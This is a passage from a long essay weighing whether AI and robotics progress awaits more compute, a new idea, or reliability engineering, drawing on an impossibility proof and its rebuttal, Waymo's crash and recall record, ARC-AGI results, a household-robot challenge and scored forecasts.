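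The case for compute is stronger for planning in words or symbols. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* describes a shift from models that apply a fixed rule learned in training to models that reason about each task as they encounter it. This works best when a program can check any proposed answer, as it can for computer code with a set of tests or for a formal proof. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of a long task with a reliable checker, and after it, it is hard to maintain that machines cannot organise long pieces of work. But nobody has a program that checks whether a bedtime story was any good or whether a guest felt welcome.

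The remaining problem is generalisation, the ability to cope with situations unlike those in the training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He thought models generalised dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a friend who also did well after only 100 hours of practice to do better in later life. Sutskever did not think that another hundredfold increase in scale would be enough to close the gap between models and people.

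The evidence for the compute side is mixed here. The CoinRun experiments suggest that training on a wide enough range of examples produces generalisation. A model can also reason through an unfamiliar task, and puzzle tests such as those of the AI researcher François Chollet are designed to measure whether it does. But a wide range of examples works partly by leaving fewer situations that are new to the model. That is enough for many purposes, but it is a different achievement from the friend's 100 hours.

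Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that faith in scaling as a route to AGI had "dissipated" and that AI agents had not proved reliable. He favours hybrids of neural networks with older methods that use explicit symbols and rules. The events of 2026 make his remark about scaling look premature as a guide to what deep learning could still do. They give more support to his proposal, since a neural network that writes proofs for a rule-based checker is roughly the sort of hybrid he recommends.

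Somebody may already have published the missing idea. On 1 January 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed. Both predictions came true. The transformer paper had appeared in June 2017, and by 2023 language models dominated discussion of AI. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and "had no idea it would be LLMs" (large language models). LeCun's 2022 proposal could be in the same position now, though the same could be said of many papers that will come to nothing.

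### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

All of these arguments are compatible with somebody having the missing idea next year. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the much stronger claim that no method of learning from data, present or future, can feasibly produce human-like behaviour. They use "hard" in the strict sense of intractable. If they are right, neither a new idea about learning nor a bigger computer would help.

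They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, with no errors in them, and use any learning method she likes. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with a behaviour b, written as another string. They call the source of the examples D. For each situation, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

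Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat random choice. The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose that 4 out of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, so random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and that situations are 100 digits long. With a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeds 25.01% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

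The proof that the task is intractable, even with a target this low, uses another problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of n digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most k digits predicts the label perfectly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which is true. This can be hard even though the two cases are so different, because labels that come from a short secret program can look exactly like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't have the program. Good ciphers work the same way. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given standard assumptions.

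Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method that always met her target. Someone could give it examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the method will eventually find one that is noticeably better than a coin toss. If none exists, every program it produces will fail the test. Testing requires only a few tens of thousands of examples to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from a coin toss. This procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

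Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that it is astronomically unlikely that anybody will build something like a human mind in the next few decades, and they call the systems that companies do build "decoys". They extend the argument to language, perception and reasoning taken separately, because people can use each of these in an unlimited range of situations. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could efficiently make the pieces and fit them together would have solved the intractable problem.

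The difficulty is that D stands for the source of human behaviour in the story of Dr. Ingenia, but for whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on a cipher. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified this as the central flaw. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, has since published his objection.

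He shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being about people, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, which machines have done well since 2012. They would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, a task a beginner could program in an afternoon. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn from every possible source, but computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s.

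If all the delivery van's addresses are on one straight road, the shortest route is obvious however many there are. To show that a particular set of addresses is difficult, somebody has to look at where they are. Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. People who play chess nearly always make legal moves, and people who talk mostly produce sentences.

Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues stress that their D is not completely arbitrary, because the proof covers only sources from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. He answers that this rules out very little, since a computer can produce ciphers efficiently too. Van Rooij and colleagues also describe their result as a lower bound, because the real task must be harder than Dr. Ingenia's idealised one. This does not follow, because although perfect data makes her task easier, having to cope with any source at all makes it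 much harder. Van Rooij and Guest have continued to cite the theorem, for instance when warning psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants.

Somebody might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as unpredictable as a cipher. People can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and no learner could predict the result without the secret key. Guerzhoy accepts this but doubts that it matters, because nobody expects human-level ability to include guessing other people's secret keys. The learner's task might also become much easier if the training data included the steps on the paper. A repair would need a part of human behaviour that is both provably unlearnable and worth learning, as well as an exact mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

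Results of this kind have a history of sounding worse than they are. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that the proof concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that practical cases are hard. But it also warns that the existence of suitable parameters is no reason to expect training to find them, and the compute side should take this seriously. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can manage with much less data than a trivial one needs. It concludes that researchers should replace such loose assumptions with stronger ones that reflect what natural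 languages are like.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper also argues from evolution. If people are physical objects, then a physical process produced creatures that talk. If producing them were intractable, then either NP-complete problems have an efficient solution, which computer scientists generally assume they don't, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level language is beyond every feasible process. It gives engineers less reassurance, because evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour and, by Cotra's estimate, used far more computation than any training run.

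So the theorem does not show that any of the five abilities is intractable. One of van Rooij and colleagues' complaints still holds, and Guerzhoy agrees with it: nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, and the fact that brains compute does not make it so. The exchange also makes Brooks's point about design more exact. No learner does well on every possible source of data, so each one succeeds through built-in assumptions that suit its source. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, whose assumptions suit pictures. He allows that even if good assumptions for learning the whole of human behaviour exist, nobody may ever find them.

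## The view that reliability and deployment are the real obstacle

On the third view, the slow part begins once a method starts to work. Developers then have to make rare failures rarer, collect data that nobody has recorded, and build machinery that survives daily use. On this view, a good laundry robot could be many years away even if the right ideas exist and compute is plentiful. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates the shortage of robot data at 100,000 years' worth, and robot hands are a separate difficulty.

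People who hold this view agree with Sutton's supporters that known methods can probably solve these problems, and with Brooks that a bigger computer alone won't. But they object to calling the remaining work "merely engineering", because that suggests a team can draw up a schedule and keep to it. Engineers often don't know which failures remain until they happen, and fixing one can cause another. They also have to satisfy regulators, insurers and the police.

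In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that safety-critical uses of AI lag decades behind the invention of the methods. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at one hospital. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that doctors already suspected an infection. Neither more compute nor a new theory of learning would have corrected that mistake.

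### How often a system may fail

Educating Silicon's 2023 essay *On the ordering of miracles* argues that machines learned to paint and write before they learned to drive mainly because of differences in how much training data exists and how often a system may fail. A car that crashes on every second trip is useless, but someone who wants a picture for a party invitation can ask for four and throw three away. Protein designers can tolerate a 90% failure rate, because they can test ten candidates and keep the one that works.

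To compare pictures with driving, the essay counts each 0.1 miles of driving as one output. People have a collision every 20,000 to 500,000 miles, depending on the kind of driving, or once every 200,000 to 5 million outputs. If a picture generator is allowed to fail half the time, a car has to fail 100,000 to 2.5 million times less often to match human drivers.

The same calculation works for more serious crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. Its figures cover the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026.

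| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | One in 265,000 miles (2.7 million outputs) | One in 1.5 million miles (15 million outputs) |
| Serious injury or death | One in 4.8 million miles (48 million outputs) | One in about 90 million miles (900 million outputs) |

Engineers call each tenfold cut in failures an extra "nine", such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability. Educating Silicon uses a rule of thumb from language models that halving the error requires ten times the data and 100 times the compute. A tenfold cut is about 3.3 halvings, so each extra nine requires roughly 2,100 times the data and over four million times the compute. Going from the standard for pictures to the standard for driving takes five or six extra nines. Five would require about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the data, and six about 10²⁰ times. (The essay's footnote says about 10¹⁵, which is too low.)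 Even if a single mile of recorded driving were enough to reach the picture standard, all the drivers in America would need more than 12,000 years to record enough for five extra nines.

Waymo has reached the driving standard, so the rule of thumb can't apply to a whole car. Educating Silicon says the rule strictly applies only to language models, though it also says driving probably follows some similar law. One reason for the difference is that a bad prediction seldom causes a crash, because the car's sensors take new readings a fraction of a second later. Engineers can also add nines by design. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, a laser scanner also misses one in 1,000, and the two fail independently. Both will then miss the same obstacle only once in a million, so the scanner adds three nines. By the rule of thumb, adding them through training would have taken about ten billion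 times the data. In practice the failures are never fully independent, since heavy fog affects both devices. A second sensor is also little help to a car that detects every traffic cone but misjudges what the cones mean.

For some desk work, a checker can make up for an unreliable system. If a program finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten, 44 attempts give it a 99% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker rejects the failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like this, where success is easy to verify, and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. This result fits the error-tolerance argument, because nothing filters out the mistakes in an open-ended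 task. It fits the missing-idea view just as well, because we can't tell from a rejection whether an agent usually does good research and made a mistake, or cannot do it at all.

A robot can check only some of its housework. It can look to see whether the washing machine is empty, but it may not find out that a jumper needed a cold wash until the jumper has shrunk. Housework also takes many steps. If a day's work takes 100 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake on only 37% of days. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. The robot will do better than this if it can notice and undo some mistakes, such as dropping a sock, so learning to recover may help more than a tenfold cut in the error rate on each step.

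### Why rare situations take so long

Driving has a long tail of rare situations that together make up a large share of what can go wrong. If there were 10,000 kinds of rare situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each occurred once in 10 million miles, a car would meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. Engineers who got the car to handle 100 of them would have dealt with only 1% of these encounters.

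A test fleet that covers a million miles a year would take about ten years to meet a situation that arises once every ten million miles. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week by February 2026, so they would meet it every two or three weeks. A company therefore needs a large fleet to find the rare failures, but it can't responsibly run one until it has dealt with most of them. Companies usually respond by expanding gradually, which takes years however fast the computers are.

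Rare failures are also slow to measure. If the chance of a fatal crash is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches 3. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse than human drivers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, on a further difficulty. Waymo keeps changing its software and its cars, so many of the miles in its record were driven by earlier versions that may have behaved differently.

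### Self-driving cars, from the desert to the city

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States, while people worked the pedals. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of desert, and the best one travelled about seven miles. The following year five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, led by Stanford's Stanley. In 2007 six vehicles completed a course of about 60 miles through a mock town, obeying traffic rules among other cars. Google hired leading members of the winning teams and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

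Many people thought self-driving was nearly solved. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, said in 2015 that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo did open a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Urmson probably knew as much about the technology as anyone, so ignorance of it does not explain his mistake.

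The long tail explains less of the thirteen years between the mock town and the Phoenix service than people who hold the third view claim. The mock town had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the lanes and stop signs. Nobody in 2007 had a dependable way to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, and the networks that made this possible spread only after 2012. The claim that the ideas already existed is much more convincing for the years since then.

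Gwern, although a strong believer in scaling, predicted in 2022 that the next two years would bring "no major progress in self-driving cars". He thought cars could not run the largest models and would still need "extreme nines of safety & reliability". He also considered the existing companies too cautious and too attached to old hardware, and suggested that a new company might have to solve the problem. He was right about the obstacle, but two years later Waymo, an existing company, was selling driverless rides to anyone in San Francisco.

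*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026. Its cars completed a record 1.53 million rides in California that month, though *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that they drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be due to luck.

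These figures come from five metropolitan areas with little snow, and the human rates exclude freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The service expanded to Denver in September, which will now give the cars a proper test in snow.

### What the cars still get wrong

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. Educating Silicon had described highways as easier than city streets because they are less varied. But in May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service nationwide after cars drove into construction zones. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) describes the software recall that followed in June. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

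Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the fault also came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of these caused a collision or an injury. Another car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo recalled all 4,488 cars but had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, so they stayed off freeways. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software.

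The cars crash far less than people do, yet they have failed at things most people manage without thinking. Both can be true because human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A machine that constantly monitors the road can have a much better record than the average driver, even if it interprets what it detects less well than a sober adult would. By the standard of an ordinary adult on an ordinary day, Waymo has passed human level in avoiding injuries on city streets, but not in handling roadworks on a freeway.

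Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of people defending the status quo against a safer technology. That may be fair to some opponents, but California acted after the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working, and it would have struggled to justify waiting until someone was injured.

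### Models, maps and people on call

Waymo's results depend on sensors, maps and road testing as well as a trained network. Its sixth-generation car has 13 cameras, four laser scanners and six radar units. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company maps the streets and runs tests with specialist drivers at the wheel before opening in a new city. The maps give the car the expected positions of lanes and junctions, so its software can focus on whatever has changed or is moving.

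In self-driving cars, learned models identify other road users, predict where they will go, and increasingly help to choose the car's path. In 2018 Waymo's researchers trained a network called ChauffeurNet to copy human drivers, and found that 30 million examples were not enough. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. The researchers had to create such situations artificially and explicitly penalise the network for collisions and for leaving the road. In 2024 another Waymo research model, EMMA, used Google's Gemini to turn camera images directly into a planned path. It could handle only a few images at a time, did not use laser or radar, and needed a lot of computation.

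Nobody outside Waymo can say how much each part contributes to its safety record. To find out, Waymo would have to remove the maps or the lasers and count the extra crashes. Tesla is a rough comparison because it relies on cameras and a network trained end to end, without detailed maps. In 2023, Educating Silicon put Tesla's driving data at 250 million miles and Waymo's at 20 million, but cautioned that the figures were not directly comparable. Waymo nevertheless carried paying passengers without a driver years before Tesla did. This suggests that sensors and maps can substitute for a lot of data, although Tesla was attempting the harder task of driving almost anywhere.

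People also help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty in February for 3,000 cars. A car sends them a question when it is uncertain, and can reject the answer. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 700,000 minutes of work a week. The cars were then giving over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each, which is too little to do much of the driving. But if a question takes ten seconds to answer, the cars could be sending about ten per ride.

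*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven self-driving companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. It also describes a case in which a Waymo car, although able to reject a remote agent's advice, relied on incorrect information from one and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

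Each side can find support in this record. People who expect more compute to solve the problem can point out that learning has taken over tasks that engineers once programmed by hand, and that a large enough model would handle a closed lane using general knowledge if it could run fast enough in a car. People who think an idea is missing reply that a new driver who has never seen a rolling police roadblock still knows not to overtake it on the shoulder. They argue that the long tail is long only for a learner that generalises badly, and that the closed-lane fault returned after the June recall because the system learns cases one by one, as they would expect. But the fault's return is weaker evidence than it looks, because stubborn software faults often come back after a first repair.

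The third view best fits driving on city streets. Waymo got its cars well below the human injury rate before anyone had worked out how to make machines generalise as people do, though it took several years longer than the optimists had predicted. The question is still open for freeways. Driving also had advantages that most household work lacks. Roads follow published standards, a car has to avoid objects rather than handle them, and a company can map a city once for thousands of cars. A laundry robot has to handle almost everything it meets, in homes that are all arranged differently and often rearranged.

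## What kind of evidence could tell the views apart

People on every side can explain Waymo's record now that they know it, so a better test is to compare the record with what each side would have expected beforehand. The aim is to find out whether a task needs a new idea or more compute, data or reliability.

### How far a result should change anyone's mind

Suppose one person thinks handling household objects is an engineering problem that more recorded demonstrations will solve, while another thinks it is a research problem that needs a new idea, perhaps about touch. Both estimate how likely robots are to do most of a list of fiddly household jobs within four months. Suppose the first says 40%, the second says 10%, and robots then do most of them. Dividing 40% by 10% gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which measures how strongly the result favours the first view over the second.

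An onlooker multiplies their existing odds for the engineering view by this ratio. Someone who thought the two views equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who favoured the research view by 9 to 1 started with odds of 1 to 9 for the engineering view and now has odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. That person can reasonably still favour the research view, but with much less confidence. If the robots had failed, the ratio would have been 60% divided by 90%, or two thirds, and the undecided onlooker's probability for the engineering view would have dropped only from 50% to 40%.

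Suppose the team then tests one of the robots in an unfamiliar kitchen, and it fails. Both people had put the chance of that at 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither should change their odds, however memorable the video is. Much of the evidence that people exchange about AI is likewise equally probable under both views.

### Scores, videos, curves and failures

A benchmark score shows how many of a fixed set of questions a system answered correctly. People tend to infer more from it because they are used to exams, which work partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives the example of vocabulary, which early intelligence tests used as a sign of a child's general ability. A program's vocabulary depends on what its designers gave it, so it doesn't indicate what else the program can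 do.

Models may also have seen the answers, since many tests are published on the web. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI checked for this by writing about 1,000 new school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Some models did up to about 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both. So memorised answers inflated some scores but did not explain the best ones.

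A demonstration video shows that a robot did something at least once. Newman warns that it may be the one success in 100 attempts, filmed in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Suppose one robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts and another in 52%. If each team makes 100 attempts and posts the best, the weaker robot has a 99.4% chance of producing a good video, and the stronger one is practically certain to. Because the two chances are nearly equal, a good video barely helps viewers tell the robots apart. Success in a single attempt announced in advance would be about 10 times as likely for the stronger robot as for the weaker one.

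Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, adds that humanoid companies' videos show robots handling objects by themselves, but people remotely operate the robots in all the live demonstrations. Public contests are better evidence because the audience also sees the failures, but they can still mislead people about how much else a robot can do. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks told *Scientific American* that a good performance at one thing fools people into assuming the robot is competent in general.

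Scaling curves are harder to cherry-pick because they include the poor results, and anyone can extend a curve and check the next point. But the best-known curves measure a model's error in predicting text, which can be a poor guide to whether it finishes a job. Mistakes compound in jobs with many steps, such as housework. In a 50-step job, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the share of finished jobs from 0.5% to 61%. The share of finished jobs may therefore stay near zero for years and then rise so fast that it looks like a breakthrough. Anyone who relies on the prediction error instead may expect a useful product much too early.

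Most people who think an idea is missing also expect error to keep falling on material that resembles the training data, but they doubt that models will cope with situations unlike it. A plot of a robot's success in unfamiliar homes against the amount of data from other homes could prove them wrong.

Unlike videos, striking failures lead people to underestimate what a technology can do. When Brooks first tried ChatGPT, he wanted to adapt a program to Apple's M1 chips, and its detailed instructions relied on functions that did not exist. By January 2026 he was describing "real progress" in AI coding assistants. It would have been wrong to conclude from the invented functions that language models could not help programmers.

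A model may also fail because it was prompted badly. Gwern writes that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Roitblat discusses a study that compared doctors using a language model with the model working alone. The researchers spent a long time refining the instructions they gave the model, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes, so the comparison partly measured who had written better instructions. Failures are stronger evidence when they persist through several new versions of a model, especially if somebody predicted that they would.

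Performance in real use is the hardest evidence to stage, but it can hide human help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up until waiting cars blocked junctions. A robotics company that uses Physical Intelligence's models reported higher success rates in its customers' order packing, along with less fatigue for its "remote intervention team". These figures may be accurate, but they describe robots and people working together, so judging what the robots can do alone requires knowing how often people step in.

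### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Gwern complains that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. He recalls that many researchers saw GPT-3 in 2020 as an absurd waste of computing power with disappointing results. Two years later, he writes, people found it boringly obvious that larger models did better, and dismissed this as "just 'engineering'". He has a point, because a critic who thought in 2020 that scaling would fail should have lost some confidence when it worked. But his complaint is fair only if the same people said both things, and he describes opinion in the field without naming anyone who changed their position.

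The usual reply is that the early tests were poor measures. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a program would need general intelligence to win at chess. The programs that eventually won did so by searching through moves and countermoves, and they could do nothing else. Roitblat concludes that nobody can infer how a machine solved a problem from the fact that it solved it.

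He illustrates this with an old puzzle: can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off? One program could try every arrangement. Another could use the fact that each domino covers one dark and one light square, while the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both programs would answer "no", so the answer wouldn't distinguish them. On a much larger board, the first would have to start its search again, while the second would answer at once.

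This justifies changing a test to find out how a machine passed it, but critics should still acknowledge what they said would be impossible. Roitblat wrote that the models of 2025 could report already published insights but could not solve insight problems with no known answer. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Claude was a newer model and a mathematician guided it, so this does not strictly refute Roitblat. But he also expected "foreseeable" models to have the same limits, and that now looks wrong.

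In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early. He filed the result under "hemming and hawing", a category for achievements that differ from what companies had promised, because remote staff help the cars and the cars do not always stop where he wants. His objection about stops is fair, since the prediction specified "arbitrary" points. The prediction did not mention remote staff, although companies in 2018 were promising cars that needed none. Most readers would probably judge the prediction wrong.

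### Having a skill and acquiring one

Chollet gave a more principled reason to distrust tests of skill in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Sutskever's two students, who practised for 100 and 10,000 hours, differ in this efficiency.

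His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made from grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only things that young children know, such as what counts as one object. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on old puzzles should help little.

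GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 76% within the organisers' compute limit and 88% with about 170 times as much compute. Supporters of scaling could point to the gain from extra compute, while critics could point to the new training method that made the extra compute useful. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles.

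A second version with harder rules followed in March 2025. The public version of OpenAI's o3 solved about half of the first set but only about 3% of the second, although at least two human testers had solved each puzzle in it. A system that had become good at learning new rules should not have failed nearly every puzzle when the rules got harder. But the organisers had left out puzzles that simple search could solve, so the second set was a biased sample, much like the tasks that Narayanan thinks produce Moravec's paradox. Less than a year later, in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 85% of the second set.

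The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer moves. People could finish all the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Those models are several versions older than the best of late 2026, and on the first two tests, launch scores were a poor guide to scores the following year.

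Chollet's definition has stayed the same since 2019 while the puzzles have changed, which is a good defence against the charge that the standard shifts whenever models meet it. The results are harder to interpret. Models have repeatedly learned to do what the puzzles require, which counts against the idea that some particular insight was beyond them. But they did so after developers had spent a great deal of effort and computation, and a percentage score alone doesn't measure the efficiency that interested Chollet.

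### Fifteen household jobs

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, set a challenge that came close to testing whether robotics needs new ideas. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he explained that robots could already fold towels because the job suits existing methods. It needs little force, no sense of touch, no finger control beyond opening and closing, and precision of only a few centimetres. He chose fifteen jobs that he thought robots could do only by overcoming these limits, and filmed himself doing them.

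| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | *Self-closing push door with a lever handle* | Self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | *Hang up a man's dress shirt and fasten a button* |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Choose the right key and turn it in a lock |
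| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks | Use a dog poo bag | *Peel an orange without tools* |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a worktop with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

To win a medal, a team had to post an uncut video at real speed. The robot had to work without human control and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He expected teams to need a month or two for the easiest jobs and a year or more for the hardest. He thought the dress shirt was three to ten years away.

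Robots completed nearly all 15 tasks within about three months. The three in italics were still unclaimed when Holson posted a harder list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. The robotics company Physical Intelligence won most of the medals. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits it with 11 of the 15, probably including one for peeling an orange, which its robot did with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) does not count the orange, which leaves ten. In the key task, the robot picked the key up from a table, but Holson had wanted someone to drop it into the robot's hand, so he left that version open.

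The company also published the robots' success rate, which is much better evidence than the videos alone. The robots completed the jobs in 52% of attempts on average. They had learned most of the jobs from less than nine hours of recordings each, after earlier training on many other robot tasks. The engineers gave the same recordings to a model that had learned from pictures and text but had none of the earlier robot training. It completed no jobs and got an average of 9% of the way through them, while the main model got 72% of the way.

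Comparisons like this are especially useful because only one factor differs. This one suggests that a lack of experience with robots limited performance, as people who blame a shortage of data would expect. It doesn't show that compute was unimportant, since both models had plenty.

The result also counts against Holson's assumption that the jobs needed new techniques. He had thought that spreading peanut butter and inserting a key required a sense of force, but he learned on a visit to the company that its robots relied entirely on cameras. He told Scientific American that he now thought home robots were at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least fifteen. He did not cut the estimate further because a robot that has learned to turn one sock might fail with a different sock, table or lamp. He said each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times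 as much data.

A Chinese company's robot has since peeled the orange by hand, according to *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), a brief news report from GMT8 Press. The harder list includes hammering in a nail, separating an egg and putting on a duvet cover, for which a robot may take 46 minutes. Holson no longer insists on real-speed video because he found it impossible to get robot companies to post any. He has certainly changed the test, but he first conceded that robots had passed the original one, and he changed his estimate because of it.

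### Who has forecast well?

Forecasts prevent people from deciding afterwards that they expected a result all along. The counts below leave out forecasts that nobody has scored.

| Forecasts | Who marked them | Right | Partly right, disputed or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern in 2022, the ten with a later verdict | Gwern | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo in 2021, about 2022 to 2024 | An outside grader | 19 | 9 | 7 |
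| Company executives on self-driving cars, up to 2017 | Brooks | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Brooks in 2018, thirteen on driving, robots and AI | Brooks | 10 | 2 | 1 |
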